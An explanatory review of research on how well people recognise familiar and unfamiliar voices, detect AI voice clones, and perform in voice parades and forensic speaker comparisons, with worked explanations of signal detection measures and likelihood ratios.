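# How reliably people can judge who is speaking and whether speech is synthetic, and what that means for human oversight of AI

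## What does judging a voice involve, and how is it measured?

Listeners learn a good deal about a speaker from sound alone, and people often rely on this in ordinary life. They answer a phone and know who is calling. An earwitness, someone who heard an offender without seeing them, may tell a court whose voice it was, and an employee may approve a payment because the request came in the manager's voice. Software can now imitate a particular person's voice well enough to deceive people who rely on recognizing it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which fraudsters used a machine imitation of a chief executive's voice to get a British energy company to transfer $243,000.

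Synthetic speech is speech audio that a machine produces, whether or not it copies anyone. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person, based on a recording of them. Someone who listens to such audio and decides whether to trust it is checking a machine's output using only their own perception. Human oversight of AI, meaning any arrangement in which a person reviews, approves or can stop what an AI system does or produces, often involves a similar judgment. Voices are a convenient test case because researchers know the right answer for every recording and can count the mistakes.

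### Recognising, matching and authenticating

A listener can identify a speaker by voice only if they already know that voice. Lavan and McGettigan (2023), in *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, present this almost as a matter of definition, because recognition requires a stored representation of that specific person, and nobody has one for a stranger. Familiarity also varies in degree. Researchers count a partner's voice, an actor's voice and a voice learned in a laboratory all as "familiar", but accuracy differs a great deal between them.

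Listeners make two kinds of identity judgement. In recognition, they decide who is speaking, and in matching, they decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. If they don't know the speaker, they can only compare voices. In a discrimination task, they hear two recordings and answer "same person" or "different people". In a sorting task, they group short clips by speaker without knowing how many speakers there are. A voice parade, which is a police line-up for voices, is harder still because listeners must compare what they hear with a voice they remember.

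An authenticity judgement is a decision about whether a recording is human or synthetic, regardless of who seems to be speaking. Listeners who don't know the speaker can't compare the recording with the real voice, so they rely on a general idea of what human speech sounds like, as *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes of its own experiments. Someone who knows the speaker well might do better.

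The word "real" causes some confusion here. In *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, listeners did a task called "Real or Not?", but every voice was human. They were judging identity, deciding whether they heard a celebrity or an impersonator. The way the question was posed also strongly affected the results. Of twelve impersonators, two usually passed as the celebrity when listeners compared a pair of clips, and four did when listeners had only a single clip and their memory of the star. Only one fooled most listeners on every task, including one where they had to pick the celebrity out of the two.

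Brain injuries separate recognition from matching more drastically. Phonagnosia is a selective difficulty in recognising people by voice. *Apperceptive and Associative Forms of Phonagnosia* (Gainotti, Quaranta and Luzzi, 2023) describes an associative form, in which patients perceive voices normally but cannot tell whether a known person's voice is familiar. Some patients can match strangers' voices but not recognise familiar ones, and others show the reverse. Lavan and McGettigan point out that the classic studies tested recognition with familiar voices and matching with unfamiliar ones, so the split could come from the task, from familiarity or from both. This ambiguity matters more for theories of the brain than for interpreting a test score, because in every case a person who matches strangers' voices well may still fail to recognise a friend's.

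Judging who is speaking is also a different task from judging whether a voice is real. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a clone to be the same person as its original about 80% of the time, but correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. Recognising someone depends on a stable representation that the listener builds over repeated exposure, whereas spotting synthetic material may depend on noticing artefacts and statistical oddities. The paper offers this to explain why skill with synthetic faces did not predict skill with synthetic voices, and its experiment does not test the explanation directly.

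A father who hears a good clone of his daughter's voice is right to think it sounds exactly like her, but wrong to conclude from this that she is on the line.

### What carries identity in a voice

Speech begins with the vibration of the vocal folds in the larynx. Listeners hear the rate of vibration, called the fundamental frequency, as pitch. It depends partly on the size and thickness of the folds. The sound then resonates in the throat and mouth, which strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. These resonances are called formants. They shift as the tongue and lips move to form different vowels, but their overall pattern also reflects the length and shape of the speaker's vocal tract. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* (Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work that found pitch and formants to be salient cues to identity for both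 familiar and unfamiliar voices. Formants and the way the vocal folds close give a voice much of its timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people saying the same word at the same pitch.

Speakers differ in anatomy, but also in accent, in prosody (the melody and timing of speech, including speaking rate, pauses and which words they stress), and in habits such as letting the voice go creaky at the end of a sentence. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adopt the phonetician Francis Nolan's idea that a voice results from an interaction between the "constraints" of the body and the "choices" a speaker makes within a language.

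Much of how a voice sounds depends on behaviour, so nobody sounds quite the same twice. People raise their pitch for babies and pets, and speak louder and higher over background noise. Whispering stops the vocal folds vibrating, which removes the pitch cue. Colds, fatigue, stress and dehydration change the voice within hours or days, and age changes it over decades. In Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, for example, her vowels moved noticeably towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Speakers can also change their voices on purpose, to disguise themselves or to imitate somebody else.

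Yang and colleagues use this evidence to argue against the word "voiceprint", which suggests a fixed mark like a fingerprint. They describe each speaker as occupying a region of acoustic space that partly overlaps with other speakers' regions. Two similar recordings may therefore come from different people, and two dissimilar ones from the same person. A feature helps identify a speaker when it varies more between people than within one person, under the recording conditions at hand.

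A listener therefore has two tasks, which Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible voices*, call "telling people apart" and "telling people together". Most older experiments tested only telling people apart. They used neutral sentences from a single recording session, which removed the variation that makes telling people together difficult. Lavan, Burston and Garrido (2019), in *How many voices did you hear?*, restored that variation by asking people to sort 30 clips by speaker. The clips lasted about three seconds each and came from different scenes of the television series *Orange Is the New Black*, with 15 from each of two characters. People who had never watched the series heard more than two speakers, and they split one woman's clips into several supposed speakers far more often than they merged the two women. People who had watched it did better.

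Familiarity seems to help because a listener has learned how much one person's voice can vary. *Listeners form average-based representations of individual voice identities* reports that people learning a new voice form a kind of summary from varied examples of it. Acoustic similarity, which cloning software aims to achieve, still affects both groups' judgments. In the 2021 experiments by Lavan, Kreitewolf and their co-authors, listeners were more likely to answer "same person" when two recordings had more similar spectra.

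### How machines produce a voice

In a standard text-to-speech system, a front end converts text into a sequence of speech sounds. An acoustic model then predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and a component called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform. Early systems instead cut up recordings of one speaker and joined the pieces, so the joins were often audible and every new voice required a new set of recordings. Neural networks improved the quality from about 2016, when Google introduced WaveNet, a network that could generate a convincing waveform itself.

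Voice cloning also uses a sample of the target person's speech. A network called a speaker encoder reduces the sample to a list of numbers, an embedding, which the acoustic model uses to render the text in that person's voice. The first neural systems needed further training for each new speaker. Most current ones are "zero-shot", meaning they can imitate a new speaker from the sample without further training, because they were trained on huge numbers of speakers.

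*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an openly released family of models that can clone a voice from a three-second sample of speech. The models were trained on more than five million hours of audio in ten languages. They can work from the sample alone, but adding a transcript of it preserves more of the speaker's prosody. The fastest configuration produces its first packet of sound in 97 milliseconds, quick enough for conversation. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also takes text and a speaker sample. It generates a coarse spectrogram piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the earlier ones, and then fills in the finer detail.

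Reports of this kind usually give a "speaker similarity" score. Guan and colleagues compute theirs by passing the clone and the reference speech through another network and comparing the two embeddings. The score is convenient for engineering, but no listener is involved, so a high score doesn't show that a person would mistake the clone for the original.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text, keeping the speaker's words but replacing the voice. *StyleStream 2.0* (Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli, 2026) does this in two stages. The first reduces the incoming speech to its linguistic content. The researchers trained it to predict the written characters through a deliberately narrow bottleneck, so that little information about the speaker gets through. The second rebuilds the speech with the timbre, accent and emotion of a target voice, taken from a reference recording. The system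 processes audio in small chunks and runs 520 milliseconds behind the speaker on a consumer graphics card, so an operator could improvise answers in another voice during a live conversation. It also accepts a written description of a voice in place of a recording, so the synthetic speech need not be a clone of anyone's voice.

A few seconds of audio convey timbre much better than manner. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the sample length from 30 seconds to 30 minutes while keeping the model fixed. Measures of speaking rate, emphasis and intonation improved overall up to around ten minutes and then levelled off, while the software's measure of timbre similarity stayed about the same throughout. Sun and colleagues add that models that minimise average error drift towards a typical speaker and lose individual detail, and that conversion systems often miss the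 accent. The accent criticism is already becoming outdated, since StyleStream 2.0 converts accent by design. A clone from a short sample may still lack habits that only people close to the speaker would notice, and how many of those people do notice is an open question.

### How researchers score a listener

When a listener labels a mix of human and synthetic clips, the hit rate is the share of synthetic clips they call synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of human clips they call synthetic. Ivory and colleagues instead treat the human voice as the thing to detect, so a "hit" in their paper is a human voice that the listener calls real.

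Percent correct combines the two rates into one number, which hides how readily a listener calls a clip synthetic. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each judge 100 synthetic and 100 human clips. Anna is suspicious, so she identifies 90 of the synthetic clips but also calls 50 of the human ones synthetic. Ben is trusting, so he identifies only 50 of the synthetic clips but calls only 10 of the human ones synthetic. Anna is right on 90 + 50 clips and Ben on 50 + 90, so both score 70%.

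Signal detection theory separates how well a listener tells the clips apart from which answer they prefer. It assumes that every clip produces an impression of "syntheticness" in the listener, that these impressions follow one bell curve for human clips and another of equal width for synthetic clips, and that the listener says "synthetic" whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

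d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) = 0. 90% lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so z(0.9) = 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(0.1) = −1.28. A d′ of zero means the listener cannot tell the two kinds of clip apart.

Response bias is the general leaning towards one answer. A common measure is the criterion, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. With synthetic speech as the target, a negative c means a leaning towards "synthetic" and a positive c a leaning towards "human". (In the paper by Ivory and colleagues the signs are the other way round, though d′ comes out the same.)

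| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 10% |
| Correct when half the clips are synthetic | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Correct when 1 clip in 100 is synthetic | 50.4% | 89.6% |

Anna and Ben are equally sensitive but make opposite mistakes. People with the same percent correct can also differ in sensitivity. Someone with no leaning toward either answer who caught 70% of synthetic clips and called 30% of human clips synthetic would also score 70%, but with a d′ of only 1.05.

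The bottom row of the table changes only the base rate, which is the share of synthetic clips among those the listeners judge. Many experiments set it at one half. When synthetic speech is rare, Ben's accuracy looks excellent and Anna's looks close to chance, although she still catches nearly twice as many fakes as he does. A person who answered "human" every time would get more right than either of them, 99%, but would catch no fakes.

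The strength of a single verdict as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For the verdict "synthetic", this is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for Anna and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for Ben, so his "synthetic" verdicts are stronger evidence than hers. For the verdict "human", the ratio is 5 for Anna and 1.8 for Ben, so her verdicts are stronger. Yang and colleagues warn against a common misreading of the ratio in forensic work, where experts weigh whether the same person is speaking in two recordings. A likelihood ratio of 5 does not mean that the hypothesis is five times as probable as its rival, because that also depends on the base rate.

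Detectors are programs that classify recordings as human or synthetic. They usually output a score, and whoever runs the program chooses the threshold that separates the two classes. Developers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic recordings labeled human equals the share of human recordings labeled synthetic. This rate is a fair way to rank programs on one set of recordings, though a user may have good reason to choose a different threshold.

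Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A listener who is right only 60% of the time when 90% sure is overconfident. Someone who reports 70% confidence on every clip and is right on 70% of them is well calibrated, but their confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Ivory and colleagues measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is 1 when every correct answer comes with more confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 when confidence doesn't help tell them apart, and below 0.5 when people tend to be more confident in their wrong answers.

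## How well do people recognise voices they know?

In *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices* (Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan, 2022), members of romantic couples picked out their partner's voice 91.3% of the time from filler sounds such as "um", which lasted 0.59 seconds on average. Neighbours and housemates have done much worse at recognising each other, even from longer recordings. Part of the gap comes from how well the listeners knew the voices, and much of the rest probably comes from how many people they had to choose between.

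### Couples listening to each other

The 16 couples had been together for at least six months, and just over five years on average. They reported talking to each other for about 35 hours a week. The researchers recorded the partners in separate booths, playing a spot-the-difference game over headsets, which produced natural conversation. One to two weeks later, each partner took the listening tests alone online.

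Participants first spent five to ten minutes learning a new voice, called "Anna" or "Adam", of the same sex as their partner. They got feedback after every answer and recognised the voice about 81% of the time during training. They then heard 60 fillers, 20 each from their partner, the trained voice and a third person whom they had heard only once. Guessing among the three possible answers would have been right 33% of the time. Participants identified the trained voice 64.4% of the time and the third person 47.2%, and most of their mistakes were confusions between those two.

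The couples' advantage came from knowing the person, not from the partners having more distinctive voices than Anna and Adam. A control group who knew none of the speakers heard the same recordings and learned the partner's voice, labelled "Beth" or "Ben", in the same short training as Anna's or Adam's. They identified Beth or Ben 62.7% of the time and Anna or Adam 65.2%.

In a second task, the couples heard short sentences read aloud. The researchers had altered some of them with software that shifted pitch and apparent vocal tract length together, so that the speaker sounded either deeper and larger or higher and smaller. The small shift changed pitch by two semitones (a semitone is a twelfth of an octave) and tract length by one, and the large shift changed pitch by four semitones and tract length by two.

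| What listeners did | Unaltered | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised their partner | 98.9% | 87.1% | 62.2% |
| Recognised the trained voice | 71.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistook the trained voice for their partner | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistook the stranger for their partner | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The shifts made people reject their real partner but rarely made them accept someone else. Kanber and colleagues think that long experience gives a listener a detailed idea of how a partner can sound, so a recording outside that range seems wrong. They acknowledge that scores for partners started higher and had further to drop, which weakens the steeper fall as evidence for this explanation. People still recognised their partner well above chance after shifts that sometimes went beyond what the speaker's anatomy could produce. They may have relied on accent, speaking rate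 or the pronunciation of particular sounds.

Listeners trained for ten minutes had no such protection. They attributed the stranger's unaltered sentences to Anna or Adam 54.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the trained voice itself. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.45, which means the listeners could barely tell the two people apart.

### Neighbours, housemates and relatives

Ladefoged and Ladefoged (1980) set a harder task in *The Ability of Listeners to Identify Voices*. One listener tried to identify 29 people he knew among 52 voices, so nearly half belonged to other people. He heard samples of three lengths and filtered versions that kept only the prosody. One listener's results can't show how well people do in general, but the task is closer to answering an unexpected call than choosing between three buttons is.

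For *On the Identification of Familiar Voices* (1995), Rosenhouse, Lavner and Gath recorded 20 men from a kibbutz in northern Israel and played the recordings to men and women who lived there. The listeners chose from a list of 28 names, without knowing which of the 28 they would hear. They identified the speaker 60% of the time from the greeting *boker tov* ("good morning"). The researchers described this as much higher than the rates in earlier work, including the Ladefogeds' experiment.

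When listeners heard only a single vowel, average recognition fell to 29%, ranging from 37.6% for "a" to 16.9% for "u". Recognition varied more between speakers than between listeners. On the greeting "good morning", individual listeners scored between 45% and 85%, while recognition rates for individual speakers ranged from 11%, for a man the listeners had lived alongside for years, to 100%. Most errors were "cannot identify" responses, and listeners seldom gave a wrong name.

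Close friends can misidentify each other's voices over the phone. Foulkes and Barron (2000), in *Telephone speaker recognition amongst members of a close social network*, tested a group of young men, university friends who had shared accommodation for two years. Ten of them and two outsiders left a scripted message on an answering machine from a mobile phone. The friends then tried to name the speakers from samples of eight to ten seconds. They consistently misidentified several of the voices, and one man failed to recognise his own. They sometimes mistook each outsider for a member of the group. The easiest speakers to identify had strong regional accents, unusually high or low pitch, or an unusually wide or narrow pitch range.

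*Machines have nothing on mum when it comes to listening* (2015), a University of Montreal press release published by PsyPost, describes an experiment by Julien Plante-Hébert with results at the other extreme. Forty-four speakers of Canadian French listened to line-ups of ten acoustically similar male voices, in utterances of one to eighteen syllables, and tried to identify the one they knew. With four or more syllables, as in *merci beaucoup*, accuracy for very familiar voices was above 99%. Listeners could not identify the speaker from shorter utterances, however well they knew him.

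### Why the scores differ so much

| Experiment | What listeners heard | Possible speakers | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanber and colleagues, partners | Filler sound | 3 | 91.3% | 33% |
| Rosenhouse and colleagues, neighbours | Single vowel | 28 | 29% | 4% |
| Rosenhouse and colleagues, neighbours | Two-word greeting | 28 | 60% | 4% |
| Plante-Hébert, very familiar voices | Four or more syllables | 10 | Over 99% | 10% |

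A listener's score can fall sharply as the number of possible speakers grows, even if their hearing and memory stay the same. Suppose a brief sound lets someone rule out any one wrong person 95% of the time, independently of the others. They will eliminate two wrong candidates in 0.95² ≈ 90% of cases, but 27 wrong candidates in only 0.95²⁷ ≈ 25%. The 95% is invented, but the results are close to the couples' score on fillers (91%) and the neighbours' score on vowels (29%), so those scores are compatible with similar listening ability. The calculation can't show how much of the gap each factor explains, because the real candidates differed in how much they resembled the speaker, and partners know each other better than neighbours do.

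The tasks also required different kinds of knowledge. Someone listening for a partner only has to notice one voice, whereas the kibbutz members had to name many. In *The processing of intimately familiar and unfamiliar voices*, Plante-Hébert, Boucher and Jemel (2021) distinguish the feeling of having heard a voice before from knowing whose it is, and link the two to different brain responses. A caller can therefore sound familiar even if the listener cannot identify them. Listeners in the Montreal line-ups only had to pick out the familiar voice, which helps to explain their very high scores.

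Longer recordings help, but duration alone is a poor guide to how well listeners will recognise a voice. The kibbutz listeners did about twice as well with short nonsense syllables containing a voiced consonant (50% to 63%) as with isolated vowels, and roughly as well as with the greeting. Moving between sounds may reveal habits of articulation that a steady vowel does not. Differences between the tests may explain why the couples succeeded on "um" when the Montreal study found a four-syllable threshold. Plante-Hébert's listeners heard ten similar voices, while the couples heard three and had just refreshed their memory of their partner's voice in the training.

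### Degrees of familiarity

For the sorting experiment with clips from *Orange Is the New Black*, Lavan and colleagues paired the characters in three different ways. The median viewer of the series heard three speakers instead of two. The median among people who had never seen it was four, seven or nine, depending on the pairing, and one person heard 17. (For the pairing with a median of four, the difference between the groups was too small to be statistically reliable.)

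The median viewer had an 81% to 93% chance of putting two clips of the same woman in the same pile, compared with 18% to 64% for the median non-viewer. Viewers typically made one or two large piles and left a few clips on their own, so even they sometimes mistook a strange-sounding clip of a woman they knew for someone else.

Watching a television series gives listeners fairly limited familiarity with a voice. Stevenage, Symons and colleagues (2020), in *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, gave a sorting task to people who knew three speakers personally and to others who did not. Familiarity helped listeners group one person's recordings together and separate similar recordings of different people. Listeners also confused some of the three speakers more easily than others, which fits the very large differences between individual voices on the kibbutz.

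People can also find it harder to recognise the voice of someone they know personally when the sounds vary. Kanber and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which students judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same lecturer. Students the lecturers had recently taught did better overall than students who didn't know them, but their accuracy fell by as much when they had to generalise across different sounds, including spontaneous laughter. They probably hadn't heard the lecturers laugh much in class.

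Kanber and her co-authors therefore treat familiarity as a continuum that depends on both the amount and the variety of a listener's experience with a voice. Emotional attachment and the distinctiveness of the voice may also matter. This seems a better account than simply dividing voices into known and unknown. The voice of a colleague of ten years may be familiar only when they give status updates, and an employee who knows a chief executive from company broadcasts has even less experience to draw on.

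A later brain-imaging study, *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025), found a possible trace of this experience. The researchers scanned 26 people while they identified the voice of a friend, colleague or partner, a voice they had learned in the laboratory, and a new voice. Participants correctly identified 98.9% of the clips of the person they knew, 87.6% of those of the trained voice and 85.4% of those of the new one. They had scored 94.7% on the trained voice at the end of the first training session, but in the noisy scanner they had to recognise it from clips they had not heard before and tell it apart from a new voice.

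The researchers recorded the pattern of activity that each clip produced in small patches of the brain, and measured how much the patterns differed between each pair of clips. The familiar person's clips produced the most varied patterns, even after the analysis allowed for acoustic differences between clips. The researchers had expected these clips to produce similar patterns, as they would if the brain reduced varied recordings to one fixed template. This greater variation appeared in regions that respond selectively to voices, faces and people, but not in the primary auditory cortex, which handles the early processing of sound.

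Kanber and colleagues suggest that the brain stores how a known voice varies, as well as a general pattern for that person. This would explain how someone can recognise their partner from a mumbled "mm" and still reject a voice as their partner's when its pitch has moved too far. But the scans can't show what information the patterns contain. Hearing a friend may also prompt more detailed guesses about the friend's mood, appearance and intentions, which would also vary from clip to clip. The experiment used only one voice at each level of familiarity, so it couldn't compare two equally familiar people.

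Some people recognise almost nobody by voice, which average scores don't show. Jarrett (2009) describes KH, a 60-year-old woman with no apparent brain damage who had always struggled to tell who was speaking. In research on celebrity voices reported in The Psychologist, 18 of 23 people with low recognition scores also had extreme difficulty imagining those voices, though they could easily imagine other sounds.

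### Altered voices, telephones and expectations

Resonance seems to matter more than pitch for recognising a voice. The kibbutz researchers later altered recordings of vowels and tested whether listeners still recognised the speaker. According to Kanber and colleagues, changing the formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) impaired recognition most, although the most useful features differed between speakers. Holmes, Domingo and Johnsrude (2018), in *Familiar Voices Are More Intelligible, Even if They Are Not Recognized as Familiar*, tested pairs of people who had known each other for at least six months. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that their results also pointed to resonance as a critical cue to identity. Listeners still understood a familiar speaker very well after the researchers altered both pitch and resonance, so a known voice can remain easy to follow even when the listener no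 longer recognises it.

Speakers can alter these cues without software. People recognise even close acquaintances less often from whispers than from normal speech, though a longer whisper restores much of the accuracy. Lavan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wagner and Köster in which listeners could not accurately recognise people they knew speaking in falsetto.

Strong emotion should also make familiar voices harder to recognise, especially when the listener has rarely heard the speaker in that state. There is little evidence on this, since the laughter result concerns lecturers and Kanber's couples heard only fillers and sentences read aloud. A parent may know how their child sounds when crying, but a colleague probably doesn't know how a coworker does, so the couples' scores are a poor guide to how either would judge a distressed call.

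Telephones traditionally carry only the frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the detail in a voice. Foulkes and Barron tested a group of friends using only phone recordings, so their results can't show how much the phone line contributed to the mistakes. In *Telephone transmission and earwitnesses*, listeners identified 76% of voices from studio recordings and 64% from telephone recordings, but they were trying to remember strangers' voices. Listeners who know the speaker might lose less accuracy, since they have more cues to use.

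Listeners in the couples and kibbutz experiments knew who might be speaking, but they were not led to expect a particular person before each clip. Phone calls often create that expectation, through a name on the screen or a "Hi, it's me" at the time a daughter usually calls. Expecting a particular person could shift a listener's response bias towards accepting the voice without changing d′. The closest evidence is Foulkes and Barron's finding that housemates sometimes mistook outsiders for friends, but that experiment did not manipulate listeners' expectations.

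### Who the other speakers were

The other speakers in these experiments used their own voices and did not imitate the person the listener knew. Kanber's couples had to distinguish their partner from two people of the same sex with the same broad accent. The kibbutz listeners had to distinguish neighbours from one another, and Plante-Hébert made the task harder by choosing voices that were acoustically alike.

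The couples almost never mistook someone else for their partner, but the other speakers were not trying to sound like the partner, as a voice clone is made to do. The altered recordings did not test imitation either. They moved the partner's voice away from its usual sound and shifted the other voices by the same fixed amounts, without trying to match them to the partner's.

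## How well do people identify a stranger's voice, and should courts rely on it?

An earwitness has often heard the voice far less than a partner would have. In *R v Khan and Bains* (2002), an English case of murder by arson, a witness picked out the younger defendant in a voice parade. The defence argued that there was too little evidence for the case to continue. The judge disagreed, treating the parade as a sufficient safeguard, and the trial ended in convictions. *Voice parade procedures* describes the case and reports two experiments on how well witnesses do in such parades.

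### Remembering a voice for five minutes

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, issued advice on voice parades in 2003. The advice is that witnesses in England and Wales hear nine voices, one of them the suspect's, for about a minute each before they choose. The first experiment kept the nine voices but shortened the samples to 15 or 30 seconds.

Each of the 92 participants heard half a minute of one man's side of a phone conversation about a crime, without knowing that they would later have to identify him. They then did a word search for five minutes with background noise playing, before listening to the whole voice parade twice. All the speakers were men aged 18 to 25 with the same southern English accent and similar pitch. Participants were told that the perpetrator might not be among them.

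When the perpetrator was in the parade, 39% of participants picked him out. When he was absent, only 6% said so, and everyone else picked an innocent man. Guessing at random among the ten possible answers (nine voices and "not present") would be right 10% of the time in either case. The longer samples made no detectable difference. In an earlier experiment by Van Wallendael and co-workers, only one participant in 76 correctly said that the voice was missing.

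Witnesses may choose someone anyway because they compare the voices with each other and take the one closest to their memory. Some voice is always the closest, so they would choose someone whether or not the offender is there. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people also chose too often in the second experiment, when some of them had to answer yes or no after each voice.

Variation in a person's voice probably matters too. A witness who has heard a stranger for half a minute on the phone doesn't know how the stranger would sound in a police interview, so a mismatch with memory is a poor reason to rule anyone out. Kerstholt and co-workers suggest that listeners can pick up on features that stay the same across the offender's recordings when he is present, and that they rely on less informative resemblances when he is absent.

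A five-minute delay makes the task easier than in a real investigation, where the delay is days or weeks. But some real witnesses hear the voice for longer than these participants did, or hear a more distinctive voice, and both make identification easier.

### Changing the parade

In a serial parade, which the Home Office recommends, witnesses answer after they have heard every voice. In a sequential parade, they answer yes or no after each one. The second experiment in *Voice parade procedures* compared the two with 91 people, mostly students. The estimated gain in accuracy from sequential parades was about 16 percentage points. But only 17% of the students in the serial condition identified the perpetrator when he was present, compared with 39% in the first experiment, so the baseline for this comparison was unstable. More than 60% of answers were wrong in every condition of both experiments.

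In *Evaluating Earwitness Identification Procedures*, Smith, Roeser and colleagues tested 533 people using the same voices. Each person heard the perpetrator for a minute and was told that he might not be in the voice parade. Half also received a stronger warning that choosing someone from a parade without the perpetrator could lead to a wrongful conviction.

| Parade and warning | Present: picked him | Present: picked someone else | Present: said "absent" | Absent: said so |
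|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, standard | 38% | 58% | 5% | 15% |
| Sequential, strong | 47% | 48% | 5% | 26% |
| Serial, standard | 47% | 44% | 9% | 14% |
| Serial, strong | 45% | 34% | 21% | 27% |

Across both procedures, 27% of people given a strong warning correctly rejected a parade without the perpetrator, compared with 15% of those given the standard warning. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a stricter threshold for choosing anyone, since they found no improvement in sensitivity. A stricter threshold should also reduce correct identifications. The raw rates did not fall (43% with the standard warning and 46% with the strong one), but each condition had fewer than 75 people, so the study could have missed a modest drop. Even after the strong warning, 73% of people who heard a parade without the perpetrator picked someone.

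The sequential parade's advantage in accuracy did not reappear. Smith and colleagues wondered whether the earlier serial group had done badly because they heard the voices twice, so they played the parade twice to another 108 people. These participants identified the perpetrator about as often as those who heard it once (45% against 47%). Some evidence suggested that sequential parades improved sensitivity when combined with a strong warning. This is worth testing again, but it is too little to base a national procedure on.

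Across all four conditions, 44% of witnesses picked the perpetrator when he was present, and 79% picked somebody when he was absent. If an innocent suspect resembles the offender no more than the other eight men do, he would receive about one ninth of those mistaken choices, so witnesses would pick him in about 9% of parades without the perpetrator. A witness is then about five times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 5. The figures from the first experiment give a ratio of about 3.7. The ratio would be lower still if the police suspected a man because he sounded like the offender, since witnesses would pick him more often than the others even if he were innocent.

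A voice identification with a likelihood ratio of five is useful but far from decisive. If the other evidence made guilt and innocence equally likely, the identification would raise the probability of guilt to about 83%. If the other evidence put the probability of guilt at only 10%, the identification would raise it to about 36%.

Leue and Wichert (2024), in *A meta-analysis on study and sample characteristics modulating mock earwitness performance*, combined 66 experiments from 46 articles. Participants did substantially better when they received the material through two senses instead of sound alone, and women did better than men. Longer stimuli also helped in line-ups that included the target. The analysis covered recall of what people had heard as well as recognition, so its results are not specific to identifying voices. Police can make little use of these results, because they can't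 choose a witness's sex or how long an offender talks, and an earwitness by definition did not see the offender. Leue and Wichert also calculated that several of the experiments had too few participants, which is consistent with the sequential result failing to replicate.

### Comparing two recordings

Courts sometimes have a recording of the offender, such as an intercepted call, and another of the defendant, such as a police interview. A judge or juror can play both as often as they like, so they don't have to remember a voice for long. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people can tell whether two such recordings are of the same speaker, under the conditions of a real case. It compared listeners with a forensic voice comparison system, software that estimates how strongly two recordings support the view that the same person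 is speaking in both.

One recording in each pair resembled a landline call with people talking in the background, and the other resembled an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds. The speakers were all Australian men, with 31 pairs from the same speaker and 30 from different speakers. The researchers recruited people with university degrees as stand-ins for judges and included 226 of them in the analysis. Of these, 169 relied on listening alone: 53 Australians, 61 North Americans and 55 Spanish speakers. The other 57, all North Americans, also saw the system's result for each pair.

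Instead of a plain verdict, listeners had to give a likelihood ratio in favour of either one speaker or two. The researchers scored the answers with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, written Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

LR is the listener's ratio in favour of "same speaker". An answer of 1 means that the voices favour neither possibility, and someone who gives it every time scores exactly 1. Lower scores are better. An answer of 100 adds only 0.01 to the total for same-speaker pairs if the speakers are the same, but adds 6.66 to the total for different-speaker pairs if they are different. An answer of 2 adds 0.58 or 1.58. Strong answers therefore improve the score only for people who are seldom wrong.

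The system scored 0.42 and the best unaided listener 0.51. Of the listeners, 63 of the 114 English speakers and 41 of the 55 Spanish speakers scored 1 or worse. Basu and colleagues describe such listeners as doing worse than a system that provides no useful information. That is correct if a court uses the listeners' numbers exactly as given, but it doesn't mean that the listeners couldn't tell voices apart.

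One listener answered 2 for every pair, changing only the direction, and scored 0.93. Another almost always answered 100 and scored 2.29. The scores imply that both were wrong on roughly a third of the pairs. They were about equally good at telling voices apart, but the second greatly overstated how strong the evidence was.

A reviewer suggested correcting the listeners' scales before scoring them. The researchers replied that nobody does this for a judge, which is a fair answer if the question is how courts behave now. The system's advantage doesn't depend on the scoring. It classified 87% of pairs correctly when only the direction of each answer was counted, and every unaided listener did worse. Some people working online may have tried less hard than a judge would, although the best of them were presumably trying.

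Familiarity with the accent and language helped listeners. Nine Australians scored better than the best North American, and the Spanish speakers did worst overall. This matters when jurors listen to recordings in a language they don't speak, as Australian juries have done with Vietnamese and Cantonese.

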